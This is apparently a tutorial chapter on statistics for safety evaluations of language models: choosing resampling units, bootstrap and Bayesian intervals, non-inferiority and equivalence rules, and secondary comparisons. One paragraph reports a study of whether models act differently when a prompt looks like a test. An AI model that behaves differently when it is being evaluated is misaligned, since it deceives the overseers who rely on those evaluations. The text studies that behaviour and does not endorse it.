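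### Choosing the unit from the estimand

The evaluator should resample whatever would change if someone repeated the study to answer the same question. What would change depends on whether the estimand covers only the tested prompts or requests in general. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) makes the same distinction for software that classifies people's texts.

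| What the claim is about | What the evaluator draws |
|---|---|
| A and B on these 2,000 prompts | Repeated answers to each prompt |
| A and B on all requests that fit the brief | Whole requests |
| Dense and mixture-of-experts architectures | Training runs and whole requests |

For a claim about a fixed set of prompts, the bootstrap redraws the answers to each prompt, so it needs at least two answers per prompt. With K answers per prompt, it captures on average only (K − 1)/K of their variance. When K is 2, that is half the variance, and the interval is about 29% too narrow unless the evaluator multiplies the variance by K/(K − 1).

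For a claim about requests in general, the evaluator resamples requests and keeps any repeated answers with their request. The evaluator doesn't need to resample those answers separately, because their randomness already contributes to the differences between requests.

A claim about architectures requires resampling both training runs and requests. The evaluator first draws training runs independently for each architecture, because nothing links a particular dense run to a particular mixture-of-experts run. All the runs answered the same requests, so the evaluator should draw one set of requests per resample and use it for every run. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a simpler method, drawing from 53 "runners" (the units that produced the answers) and then drawing test cases separately for each. The paper acknowledges that this accounts for dependence within a runner but not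 for the runners sharing cases.

Bootstrapping without resampling the training runs supports a narrower claim. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) averages its results over several random seeds and resamples only the test examples, so its intervals apply only to the models trained for that paper.

The right grouping is sometimes unclear. For example, several of the 250 requests might describe variations of the same fraud, and then they would not be independent either. *MisleadQA* handles this by repeating its analysis with 132 broader groups instead of the 489. If the evaluator does the same and the interval grows substantially, the wider interval is the safer choice.

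### Redrawing the phrasings as well

In a nested, or hierarchical, bootstrap, the evaluator draws a request and then draws 8 of its phrasings with replacement instead of keeping all 8. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) uses this method for conversations between models, and its intervals are about 1.5 times as wide as those from an ordinary bootstrap.

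The second draw can make an interval too wide. The average difference for each request already contains noise from its particular phrasings, and redrawing the phrasings adds most of that noise again. In the running example, the variance of a request's average difference is

0.0068 + 0.0611/8 ≈ 0.0144

where 0.0068 is the variance between requests and 0.0611 the variance between phrasings of one request. The second draw adds another 7/8 × 0.0611/8, or 0.0067. The standard error rises from 0.76 to 0.92 pp and the interval becomes −1.0 to +2.6 pp. With 250 requests there is no good reason to accept that loss of precision.

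In Anglin's simulations, the nested bootstrap worked better in some studies with few units. Anglin measured coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value, for a classifier that is right about 90% of the time. With 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, nominal 95% intervals had 91.7% coverage when Anglin resampled whole people and 94.7% with the nested method. With about three texts per person, resampling whole people gave close to 95% coverage, and the nested method's coverage was too high. All these results include a small correction that adds one artificial person with one correct and one incorrect label.

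The nested method probably succeeds with 20 people because two errors happen to cancel. A percentile interval from 20 units is about 9% too narrow, because it slightly underestimates the variance and doesn't account for the uncertainty of estimating it from so few units. In Anglin's setup, the second draw widens the interval by about 11%. The errors would not cancel like this with other numbers of people or texts, so the nested bootstrap does not generally correct for having few units.

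### Percentile, bias-corrected and studentized intervals

The percentile method in step 5 works well when the resampled differences are spread evenly around the observed one. With rare failures or few requests, the distribution can be lopsided. The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, therefore reads off different percentiles. It uses

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

where z is −1.96 for the lower end and +1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a value on the bell curve into a percentile. The bias term z₀ depends on the share of resampled differences below the observed one. The acceleration a measures skewness, which the evaluator estimates by leaving out one request at a time. If 52% of the resampled differences are below the observed one and a is 0.02, the interval runs from the 3.7th to the 98.4th percentile. When z₀ and a are both zero, it is the same as the percentile interval.

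A studentized interval accounts for uncertainty in the standard error. In each resample, the evaluator subtracts the observed difference from the resampled one and divides by the resample's own standard error. The percentiles of these ratios replace ±1.96 in the usual formula. This often helps in small samples, but it can fail badly when some resamples contain so few unsafe answers that their standard errors become unstable.

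This happened in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which examines whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The study had 20 test items with 84 answers each. For refusals, the ordinary p-value was 0.050 and the studentized bootstrap gave 0.062. For harmful answers, which were rarer, the ordinary p-value was 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because 99.5% of the resamples had an effect in the same direction and a few with unstable standard errors had inflated the bootstrap p-value. That reasonably explains the 0.18, but ordinary p-values also tend to be too small with 20 clusters, so a cautious reader would treat the result for harmful answers as unsettled.

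The percentile method should be adequate for 250 requests. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* proves that percentile and BCa intervals are both valid as the number of items grows, but such a proof can't show how many items are enough.

The number of resamples is easier to choose. The random error in each end of a percentile interval is about 2.7 times the standard error, divided by the square root of the number of resamples. For A and B, that is about 0.06 pp with 1,000 resamples and 0.02 pp with 10,000. Either number is enough when the upper end is 2.3 pp and the margin is 2 pp, but 10,000 resamples take only seconds to compute, and the added precision matters when the upper end is close to the margin. More resamples add no information about the models. For example, *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* draws 20,000 resamples for one analysis,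 but from only 29 tasks.

For the running example, the evaluator could write:

The evaluator draws 250 requests with replacement from the original 250, keeping the 8 phrasings of each request together, and uses the same draw for both models to compute B's unsafe rate minus A's. Repeating this 10,000 times gives 10,000 differences, and the 95% interval runs from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile. The evaluator stores the code and its random seed before collecting B's answers.

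### How often the intervals are right

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the coverage of several kinds of interval in simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the familiar interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate, because it implies that averages of many independent results are nearly normally distributed.

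A simulation study tested interval methods on 80,000 generated data sets with known true rates. For one model and 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. The percentile bootstrap also had coverage below 95%, so it does not solve the problem of a small sample. For a single rate, the Wilson interval, an older formula that pulls the estimate slightly towards one half, performed well. For comparisons of two models on the same questions, every method except the Bayesian ones had coverage well below 95% in the smallest samples.

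Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior distribution describing how plausible each rate was beforehand. Their main simulations favored these intervals by drawing the true rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian methods assumed. When they repeated the simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation. The evidence against using the normal approximation in small samples is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

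Low failure rates make the problem worse. In Anglin's simulations of independent texts, percentile bootstrap intervals rarely reached 95% coverage when the true rate was 95%, with samples of up to 250 texts. The same applies to an unsafe rate of 5%, because swapping the labels doesn't change the coverage. BCa intervals did better but still fell short in small samples. Adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling brought coverage to 95% or more. These results are for single rates, so they show where to be careful but don't give the coverage of intervals for a paired difference.

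Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't specify how many questions are enough for the normal approximation to be safe. The comparison of A and B, with 250 requests and 136 discordant pairs, should be large enough for a percentile interval. The weapons prompts come from only about a dozen requests, so the same method would be unreliable for them even if both models had failed several times.

### Why three training runs are too few

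The bootstrap fails when there are very few units to resample. Three runs give only ten distinct resamples, because the order of the draws doesn't matter. The chance of drawing the lowest run three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. This exceeds 2.5%, so the lower end of a 95% percentile interval is the lowest of the three results, and the upper end is likewise the highest. *The Deterministic Horizon*, which had three runs for each result, reported standard deviations instead of bootstrap intervals for this reason.

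An interval from the lowest to the highest of three runs misses the true average whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. If each run is equally likely to fall on either side, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

*Commutator Memory* (2026) shows how much the choice of resampling unit can matter in such a small study. Each comparison had ten trials from each of three seeds. Resampling the 30 trials individually gave positive results for all six original comparisons, but resampling the three seeds gave intervals above zero for only three. The paper rightly calls the second set of intervals descriptive rather than formal 95% intervals.

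A comparison of two architectures with three runs each has more possible resamples, but the interval is still too narrow. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 pp, the bootstrap interval extends about 2.0 pp in each direction, while the formula with t = 2.78 gives 3.4 pp. A developer could then wrongly conclude that the architectures differ by less than the margin. With so few runs, the t formula is better, though it assumes that run results follow a normal distribution.

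### Testing the method on data with no difference

Other researchers' simulations can't guarantee that a method works for a particular evaluation. Evaluators can check by applying the method to data in which they know there is no difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) did this in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* and found a problem.

Researchers tested whether giving models tools, such as a program that counts the atoms in a molecule, makes comparisons between models depend less on how a question is worded. For each pair of models, they measured how much the accuracy gap varied across five wordings. They used the bootstrap to test whether this variation differed with and without tools. Each of the 1,000 resamples used the same questions for both models and all wordings.

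One check of the method randomly split the results from a single condition into two artificial conditions and compared them. At the 5% level, the bootstrap reported a difference at most 4% of the time for most contrasts, but for one contrast on the molecule questions it did so in 12% of 600 simulated comparisons. This is probably because the quantity being measured was a range, the largest gap minus the smallest, and the bootstrap is less reliable for extremes than for averages.

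For that contrast, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski switched to a test that randomly swaps the two conditions' labels within each question. Its false-positive rate was 6.7% in 180 simulated comparisons, which is compatible with 5%. On the real data, the number of model pairs whose gap moved significantly more with tools rose from 34 to 39 out of 60. They still treat these counts as exploratory because the simulated conditions had equal accuracy and the real ones did not.

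The evaluator of A and B can run a similar check before testing B. The evaluator first collects two sets of answers from A to all 2,000 prompts and labels one set "old" and the other "new". The evaluator then swaps the labels for a random half of the prompts, computes the bootstrap interval, and repeats this 1,000 times with new swaps. About 50 of the intervals should exclude zero. If 120 do, something is wrong with the code or the method.

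### Other methods and what they assume

A clustered standard error gives almost the same interval as the bootstrap without any resampling. If d is the difference on a single prompt, d̄ is the average over all N prompts, and the inner sum runs over the phrasings of one request, the formula is

SE = √(Σ_requests (Σ_phrasings (d − d̄))²) / N

In the five-request study, the average net difference per request is 0.8, and the five requests deviate from it by 1.2, −0.8, −1.8, −0.8 and 2.2. The squared deviations sum to 10.8, so the standard error is √10.8/40, or 8.2 pp. Extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate gives an interval of −6 to +26 pp, close to the bootstrap's −5 to +27.5. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* reports similarly close values on real data, with 0.004144 from the formula and 0.004151 from the bootstrap for the top-ranked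 model.

The formula also assumes that the estimate is normally distributed. With few requests, the evaluator should replace 1.96 with a value from the t distribution. For five requests that value is 2.78, which widens the interval to −13 to +33 pp. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, this kind of adjustment raised the coverage of one interval from 93.0% to 94.7%, which was as good as the nested bootstrap's coverage.

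A permutation test measures how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the labels A and B were arbitrary. The evaluator randomly swaps the labels for whole requests and recalculates the difference. In the five-request study, only the net differences of 2, −1 and 3 can change sign. Of the eight possible combinations of signs, four give a total of at least 4 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.5. The test doesn't require a normal distribution and works with few requests, but it assumes that the labels are interchangeable when the models are equally safe. It also tests only whether the difference is zero, while the developer needs to know whether it is below 2 pp. If B were truly 2 pp worse, the labels would not be interchangeable.

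Mixed models, which Keller and colleagues recommend, can include terms for each request and each phrasing, but the result depends on including the right terms. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, compared ways of splitting and labelling documents for a search system. They planned four comparisons in advance, took paired differences for each of 951 queries about Wikipedia articles, and resampled whole articles 10,000 times. All four differences were significant with this bootstrap, but only one was significant with the mixed model they had planned as a secondary check. For the comparison of real section headings with shuffled ones, the bootstrap's p-value was 0.017 and the mixed model's was 0.487.

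The reason was that the mixed model had a term for each article but none for each query, so it treated the difficulty of the queries as noise even though both systems had answered the same ones. Kuehlkamp and colleagues kept the bootstrap as the primary method, which seems right for paired data. On a larger set of 4,303 questions, the mixed model agreed with the bootstrap on all four comparisons, even without query terms. An evaluator comparing A and B with a mixed model would need a term for each prompt as well as one for each request.

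Hierarchical Bayesian models add prior distributions to the same structure. *HiBayES*, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits them to evaluations with several levels, such as repeated attempts at tasks within subject areas. The institute developed it partly because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run, which keeps samples small. The model estimates all the groups together, so the estimate for a group with few results also draws on data from the others. It produces a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its priors are right.

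UK AISI applied the framework to three real evaluations. In one, a comparison of two language models, the framework produced differences similar to those from conventional t-tests but gave more detail about their size and uncertainty. In another, it handled agent tasks that the models had always or never solved, which ordinary formulas handle badly. These examples show that the framework is practical, but they don't measure its coverage, because nobody knows the true values in real evaluations. Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues support Bayesian methods in small samples, but they used simpler statistical models.

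Three training runs per architecture are too few for the percentile bootstrap to produce a reliable interval. A hierarchical model can produce an interval, but the width would depend heavily on the prior for how much runs vary, because three runs contain little information about that variation. The developer could base the prior on published results, such as the standard deviation of about 3.4 pp from Chang and colleagues' small models, and report how the interval changes if the prior is based on 1.5 pp instead.

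## Turning the interval into a decision

When the evaluator resamples whole requests, the 95% interval for the difference between B and A runs from −0.7 to +2.3 pp. The developer's margin is 2 pp, so the interval contains both zero and the margin. To decide whether to replace A, the developer needs a rule that covers every position the interval could take, and the evaluator should write it down before B answers any prompts.

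### What each position of the interval means

The usual rules compare the ends of the interval with zero and with the margin:

- B is worse than A if the whole 95% interval lies above zero, and better (superior) if the whole interval lies below zero.
- B is non-inferior if the upper end of the 95% interval is below +2 pp.
- B is equivalent if the 90% interval lies entirely between −2 and +2 pp.
- The result is inconclusive if the 95% interval contains +2 pp, because B may or may not be worse by more than the margin.

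Applied to five possible intervals, they give these verdicts:

| 95% interval | Compared with zero | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 to −1.0 pp | Better | Yes | No | B is safer than A |
| −0.3 to +1.9 pp | No difference shown | Yes | Yes | Any increase is smaller than the margin |
| +0.4 to +1.6 pp | Worse | Yes | Yes | B is less safe, but by less than matters |
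| −0.7 to +2.3 pp | No difference shown | No | No | Inconclusive |
| +2.3 to +4.1 pp | Worse | No | No | B is less safe by more than the margin |

The second and fourth rows both show the running example, but only the fourth accounts for the clustering of phrasings. An evaluator who wrongly treated the 2,000 prompts as independent would therefore approve B when the correct analysis does not justify approval.

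In the third row, B is both worse than A and non-inferior to it. The FDA includes this case among its illustrations of possible trial results, and it occurs in model evaluations too. Gringras found that ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, changed the measured safety rate significantly (p = 0.017) but by less than the 2 pp margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences of at most 4.8 pp between the two languages for four models, all of which passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 pp. A report on a result like the one in the third row should say both that B is significantly worse and that it is non-inferior, so that readers neither miss the increase nor overestimate it.

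An interval of +0.5 to +3.5 pp would show that B is worse but not whether the increase exceeds the margin, so B would not pass.

An evaluator can draw several of these verdicts from one 95% interval without raising the risk of error, because all of them are correct whenever the interval contains the true difference. Testing several outcomes does raise that risk and requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

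### The two tests behind the equivalence rule

Drug regulators needed an equivalence rule to decide whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream to the same extent as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, studied the method that evaluators now call TOST, for "two one-sided tests". TOST starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least the margin, not that they are equally safe. For A and B, the evaluator tests two null hypotheses:

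1. B is worse by 2 pp or more. The estimate is (2 − 0.8)/0.76 = 1.58 standard errors below +2, which gives a p-value of 0.057.
2. B is better by 2 pp or more. The estimate is (0.8 + 2)/0.76 = 3.68 standard errors above −2, which gives a p-value of 0.0001.

B counts as equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05, so the result depends on the larger one. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that larger value as the TOST p-value. For B it is 0.057, so B narrowly fails the test. Without clustering it would have been 0.02.

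The interval is 90% because each of the two tests uses a 5% threshold, which corresponds to an interval that leaves out 5% at one end. Together they leave out 10%, and Schuirmann notes that TOST gives the same verdict as checking whether the 90% interval fits inside the margins. The true difference can't be both at least +2 and at most −2, so at most one of the two null hypotheses can be true, and the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%, not 10%.

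Some regulators are stricter. The EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft whose public consultation ended in May 2026, calls for a 95% interval in equivalence comparisons as well. This lowers the maximum error rate to 2.5% and prevents contradictory results. For example, if the estimate for B had been +0.6 pp with the same standard error, the 90% interval would have ended at +1.85 pp and the 95% interval at +2.1 pp. B would then have counted as equivalent to A but not as non-inferior, even though showing that B is within 2 pp of A in both directions also shows that it is less than 2 pp worse. A developer using both rules should therefore use the 95% interval for both.

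A reader can't always tell whether two models are equivalent from an interval reported to test for a difference, or vice versa. Singh compared two methods of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 pp, with a 95% interval of −2.24 to +1.34 pp. That interval extends past a margin of 2 pp, but the 90% interval, which is used to judge equivalence, might not. Singh did not record the 90% interval and so gives no verdict on equivalence.

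Non-inferiority is the better rule for deciding whether to replace A with B, because a developer has no reason to reject a model for being much safer. In the first row of the table, B fails the equivalence test for that reason. Equivalence is useful when a change in either direction would be a problem. For example, if an evaluator wants to keep using old safety results for a compressed copy of a model, the copy should be neither more nor less safe than the original.

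Passing a non-inferiority test doesn't justify calling the models "equivalent" or "similar". The FDA rarely accepts that conclusion, and it expects a study that aims to show similarity to justify a margin in advance, usually a smaller one.

### How often the rule gives the wrong answer

With a standard error of 0.76 pp, the upper end of the interval is 1.49 pp above the estimate. B therefore passes if its estimated difference is below 2 − 1.49 = 0.51 pp. The chance of this depends on the true difference:

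| True difference | Chance that B passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| +0.8 pp | 35% |
| +2 pp | 2.5% |

The rule protects users well against a model that is 2 pp worse, but it fails to approve an equally safe model a quarter of the time. If B really is 0.8 pp worse, which the developer has said is acceptable, the rule will fail to approve it in about two studies out of three. Only a larger study can improve these chances without weakening the protection.

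The 2.5% is the share of unacceptable models that pass. The share of passing models that are unacceptable also depends on how many of the candidates are unacceptable. Suppose that half of the candidates a developer tests are as safe as A and half are 2 pp worse. Of 1,000 candidates, about 375 safe ones and 12 or 13 unsafe ones would pass, so about 3% of the approved models would be unacceptable. If nine in ten candidates were 2 pp worse, that share would rise to 23%. A developer with a poor record of safety training therefore needs stronger evidence than the usual interval provides.

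### Who has to prove what

A developer could use a more lenient rule and approve B unless the study shows that it is worse, with the whole 95% interval above zero. Increasing the size of the study has opposite effects under the two rules. This table assumes that the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts.

| Prompts | Lenient rule approves a model that is 2 pp worse | Non-inferiority rule approves a model that is 2 pp worse | Non-inferiority rule approves an equally safe model |
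|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 25% | 2.5% | 75% |
| 20,000 | Almost never | 2.5% | Almost always |

The lenient rule rewards testing very little, as the 87% in the first row shows. Under the non-inferiority rule, testing little doesn't help an unsafe model pass and makes it hard for a safe one to pass, so a developer who believes B is safe has a reason to test more prompts. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the same reversal for TOST, which shifts the burden of proof to whoever claims equivalence.

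Researchers often treat the lenient rule as valid. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal. Almost all of those claims rested on a non-significant result.

Before TOST, drug researchers tried to fix the lenient rule by adding a condition on power. They accepted two drugs as equivalent if the difference was non-significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann showed that this penalises precision. With a margin of 20 units, an observed difference of 10 passes if the standard error is 6 but fails if it is 2, because the difference is then significant. Similarly, if we ignore clustering, B would pass with 2,000 prompts but fail with 20,000 prompts and an interval of +0.4 to +1.2 pp, even though the larger study gives much better evidence that the increase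 is below 2 pp.

The power condition doesn't control errors reliably either. The significance test uses a 5% threshold, but Schuirmann calculated that the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence could reach 6.0% in a trial with about 12 people and 9.6% in a larger one, and that it approaches 20% as trials grow. TOST behaves more sensibly because greater precision makes it easier to pass, and no result passes if the data are too noisy. With a 2 pp margin, no model could pass once the standard error exceeded about 1.2 pp.

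Under the non-inferiority rule, carelessness in a study can make a worse model more likely to pass. Mistakes that blur the two conditions together usually hide the difference between them, which is a drawback when researchers are looking for a difference but helps the new model pass a non-inferiority test. Suppose that B is truly 3 pp worse, but a software fault sends half of its prompts to A. The expected difference falls to 1.5 pp, and B's chance of passing rises from less than 0.1% to about 10%. Adding prompts raises that chance further, to about 55% with 20,000 prompts. The FDA warns that researchers usually can't adjust for poor study quality afterwards.

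Similarly, if the evaluator fills in missing labels at the same unsafe rate for both models, the models will look more alike than they are. The EMA advises against such methods in the main analysis of equivalence and non-inferiority trials.

Evaluators can guard against this by including a comparison with a known difference. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared versions of the router in a mixture-of-experts model and found many of them equivalent. It also tested a different kind of router, which had a clearly lower prediction error (the 90% interval for the difference excluded zero), so the measurements could detect a difference. For A and B, evaluators can include the checkpoint from before safety training, which the developer has already used to set the margin.

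### What follows an inconclusive result

The developer has to specify in the plan what it will do if the result is inconclusive, because this will happen often even if B is exactly as safe as A. Otherwise, a developer under pressure to launch can treat "not shown to be unsafe" as permission, which brings back the lenient rule.

The simplest option is to keep A in service. The developer can then improve B or add a filter. The developer can also release B on a limited basis, but only if the plan describes the limits in advance and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable at that scale.

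The evaluator can also collect more data. If they test a second batch of 250 requests whenever the first is inconclusive, analyse all 500 together, and use the ordinary 95% interval both times, a model that is 2 pp worse has about a 4% chance of passing instead of 2.5%. Extending the interval by 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96 at both stages brings that chance back to 2.5%. If the estimate stayed at +0.8 pp, the interval from the combined data would end at +1.97 pp, and B would just pass. Repeating the whole study with new requests until B passes is riskier, because a model that is 2 pp worse would have a 12% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

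Researchers should not change the standard after seeing the results. The EMA says that companies should not choose an arbitrary margin just so that an affordable trial can meet it, and that they can rarely switch to claiming non-inferiority after a trial has failed to show superiority. It also warns that meeting the margin does not guarantee approval, because regulators still weigh the benefits, the risks and the quality of the trial.

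For the running example, the plan could say:

> The evaluator computes the 95% interval for the primary estimand by resampling whole requests. If the upper end is below +2 pp, B is non-inferior, and the developer may replace A with B if B meets the other conditions in this plan. If the lower end is above +2 pp, the developer rejects B. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive and A stays in service. The evaluator publishes the interval and does not add prompts to this study or change its margin.

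Under this plan, the interval of −0.7 to +2.3 pp keeps A in service.

### A study that could not answer its own question

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) gives a real example of an inconclusive result. The study was about programming, but its result is open to the same problem of interpretation as a safety comparison. Two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, each attempted 72 tasks, and an automatic check rejected some of their first answers. Rykhtik compared keeping the first answer, asking the model for a fresh one (a redraw), and asking it to repair the rejected one. Under the study's plan, a difference of 10 percentage points counted as meaningful.

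| Model | Comparison | Difference | 95% bootstrap interval | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith | Redraw minus first answer | +8.3 pp | +2.8 to +15.3 | 0.031 |
| Ornith | Repair minus redraw | −6.9 pp | −12.5 to −1.4 | 0.0625 |
| Gemma | Redraw minus first answer | +6.9 pp | +1.4 to +13.9 | 0.0625 |
| Gemma | Repair minus redraw | +1.4 pp | −4.2 to +8.3 | 1.0 |

None of the four differences was significant after correcting for four comparisons. In the second and third rows, the bootstrap interval excludes zero, but the exact test is not significant even without the correction. For Gemma, the redraw improved five tasks and worsened none. As in Sethi's study, the exact test would have needed a sixth change in the same direction to reach significance. The bootstrap resamples only the observed tasks, and since none of them got worse, no resample can have a negative difference. A resample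 has a difference of zero only if it misses all five improved tasks, which happens about 0.6% of the time, so the lower end of the interval has to be above zero. The exact test is more trustworthy with so few discordant pairs, and Rykhtik had named it as the formal test in advance.

Rykhtik later added much more cautious intervals, and all four included zero, +10 pp and −10 pp. For Gemma's redraw, the interval was −24.0 to +35.9 pp. The study therefore showed neither a meaningful improvement nor the absence of one, and Rykhtik doesn't claim that the methods are equivalent. These intervals are wide partly by design, because each combines 24 separate intervals. A less cautious reader might have declared repair and redraw equivalent for Gemma based on the bootstrap interval in the last row, which lies entirely within 10 pp of zero. The same 72 tasks could lead to different conclusions depending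 on the method, so a plan has to specify both the margin and the interval that will be used for the decision.

### Bayesian rules

Some statisticians would prefer a rule based on the probability that B is acceptable, which is what the developer wants to know. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian analysis rather than a confidence interval. Bayesian analysts often define a *region of practical equivalence*, here −2 to +2 pp, and declare the models equivalent if the 95% credible interval lies inside it. For non-inferiority, they can require a 97.5% probability that the difference is below +2 pp.

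If all differences are equally plausible under the prior distribution, the probability that B is less than 2 pp worse is about 94%. This probability is easier to understand than a p-value of 0.057, but B still fails, as it does under the ordinary rule.

An informative prior can change the verdict. Suppose the developer argues that new models are usually about as safe as old ones and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 pp. The probability rises to 99.3%, and B passes. If the prior is instead centred on +1 pp, on the grounds that new models have tended to be a little worse, the probability is 96.9%, and B fails. Under the developer's prior, the probability was already 97.7% before B answered any prompts, so most of the confidence came from the prior.

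Bayes factors separate the two contributions. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. *baymedr*, a software package for medical researchers, computes it for superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority designs. With the prior centred on zero, the data are only 3.4 times more probable under "less than 2 pp worse" than under "at least 2 pp worse". Bayes factors still depend on how the prior spreads its probability within each hypothesis, and *baymedr* leaves the choice of equivalence interval to experts or regulators.

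Bayesian rules are most useful when the evaluator has relevant earlier data, such as the results of ten previous replacements. The plan should specify the prior and require the verdict to be reported under a more pessimistic one as well. If B passes only under the developer's prior, the result is inconclusive.

### Minimising expected loss

A decision theorist might object that both kinds of rule leave out the costs of the two possible mistakes. Under an expected-loss rule, the developer assigns a cost to each outcome and chooses the option with the lowest average cost. Suppose that B would save $30,000 a month and that each additional unsafe answer causes $20 of damage. With 100,000 harmful requests a month, an increase of 0.8 pp means 800 more unsafe answers and $16,000 of damage. This is less than the savings, so the developer would choose B, even though the non-inferiority study was inconclusive.

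This calculation makes the trade-off explicit, but it has a serious flaw as an approval rule because it ignores the estimate's uncertainty. A study with 200 prompts leads to the same decision as one with 20,000 if both find an increase of 0.8 pp. If a model is truly 3 pp worse, the estimated increase would still fall below 1.5 pp, the developer's break-even point, about 27% of the time with 200 prompts and about 2% of the time with 2,000.

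Expected loss can account for the study's size if the cost of an unsafe answer isn't constant. The abuse team can follow up 2,000 additional unsafe answers a month, and any beyond that would probably do more damage. With a flat prior and an estimate of +0.8 pp, the expected number beyond the team's capacity is about 20 a month if the study used 2,000 prompts, but about 480 if it used 200. Assigning those answers a higher cost makes B look worse in the smaller study, as it should. But the result then depends on a second cost that is even harder to estimate than the $20. Expected loss is therefore a good way to choose the margin and to decide whether more testing is worth its price, while the non-inferiority rule is easier for outsiders to check.

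### The case against fixed thresholds

With any fixed margin, nearly identical results can lead to different decisions. B passes if its interval ends at +1.99 pp and fails if it ends at +2.01, although the evidence is practically the same. The choice of margin can also change the conclusion substantially. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of the ten pairs of routers were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in prediction error, and all ten were with 0.03. Critics of thresholds would rather publish the estimate and interval and let people judge.

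The evaluator can help them by giving the verdict at several margins. Gringras reports results at 1, 3 and 5 pp as well as 2, and *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses margins of 5 and 7 points as well as its main one of 3. For B, a reader would learn that the study rules out an increase of 2.5 pp but not one of 2 pp. Reporting the exact p-value also helps because, as *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* points out, it gives a continuous measure of how far the data depart from the null hypothesis, which "p < 0.05" does not.

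But the stated error rate of 2.5% no longer applies if the people who want to launch B can decide, after seeing the interval, that +2.3 pp is close enough to 2. A fixed rule is most valuable in borderline cases like this, where an interested party has the most room to argue. The developer can still overrule it, but should then publish the original verdict and the reasons for overruling it.

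## Handling the secondary comparisons

The decision rule covers only one difference, B's overall unsafe rate minus A's. The developer will also want to know other things, such as whether B is more likely than A to give in when a user keeps asking. The number of comparisons grows quickly. Four benchmarks with five categories of harm each, run with two system prompts, give 40 comparisons between the two models.

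If two models are equally safe, the chance of at least one false positive in four independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With 40 tests, it is 87%. This chance is called the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests the evaluator counts together. Tests that use the same prompts tend to produce false positives together, which usually lowers the rate, but an evaluator who picks out the most striking of 40 results will still often find a significant difference between two equally safe models.

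Drug researchers have the same problem because most trials measure several outcomes, or endpoints. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) is the agency's final guidance on this problem. Eglovitch (2022) reported in *FDA finalizes multiple endpoints guidance* that the agency is concerned that more endpoints lead to more false conclusions about a drug unless researchers adjust for the number of endpoints. In their *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"* (2022), the economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich welcomed the guidance and described the area as "quite confused (and confusing!)".

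### Primary, secondary and exploratory comparisons

The evaluator can avoid much of the problem by deciding in advance how much weight each comparison will carry.

| Label | What the plan fixes | What the report can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | One comparison, with its margin and decision rule | Whether B passes |
| Secondary | A short list, with one correction for the whole list | That B is better or worse in a named setting |
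| Exploratory | At most the intention to look | That a difference is worth testing on new prompts |

A single primary comparison needs no correction, because the evaluator can't pick the most favorable of several results. An exploratory result can be as true as a primary one, but the evaluator may have noticed it only because it was large. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quoted the FDA's earlier draft on trials that fail on their planned endpoints. According to the draft, analyses that researchers choose afterwards can suggest hypotheses but "do not yield definitive results", because the wish for success can influence the choice.

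Suppose the evaluator names four secondary comparisons between A and B and adapts the same 250 requests to each setting. The evaluator then tests whether the models' unsafe rates differ at all in each one.

| Setting | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at each prompt | +3.5 pp | 1.2 pp | 0.004 |
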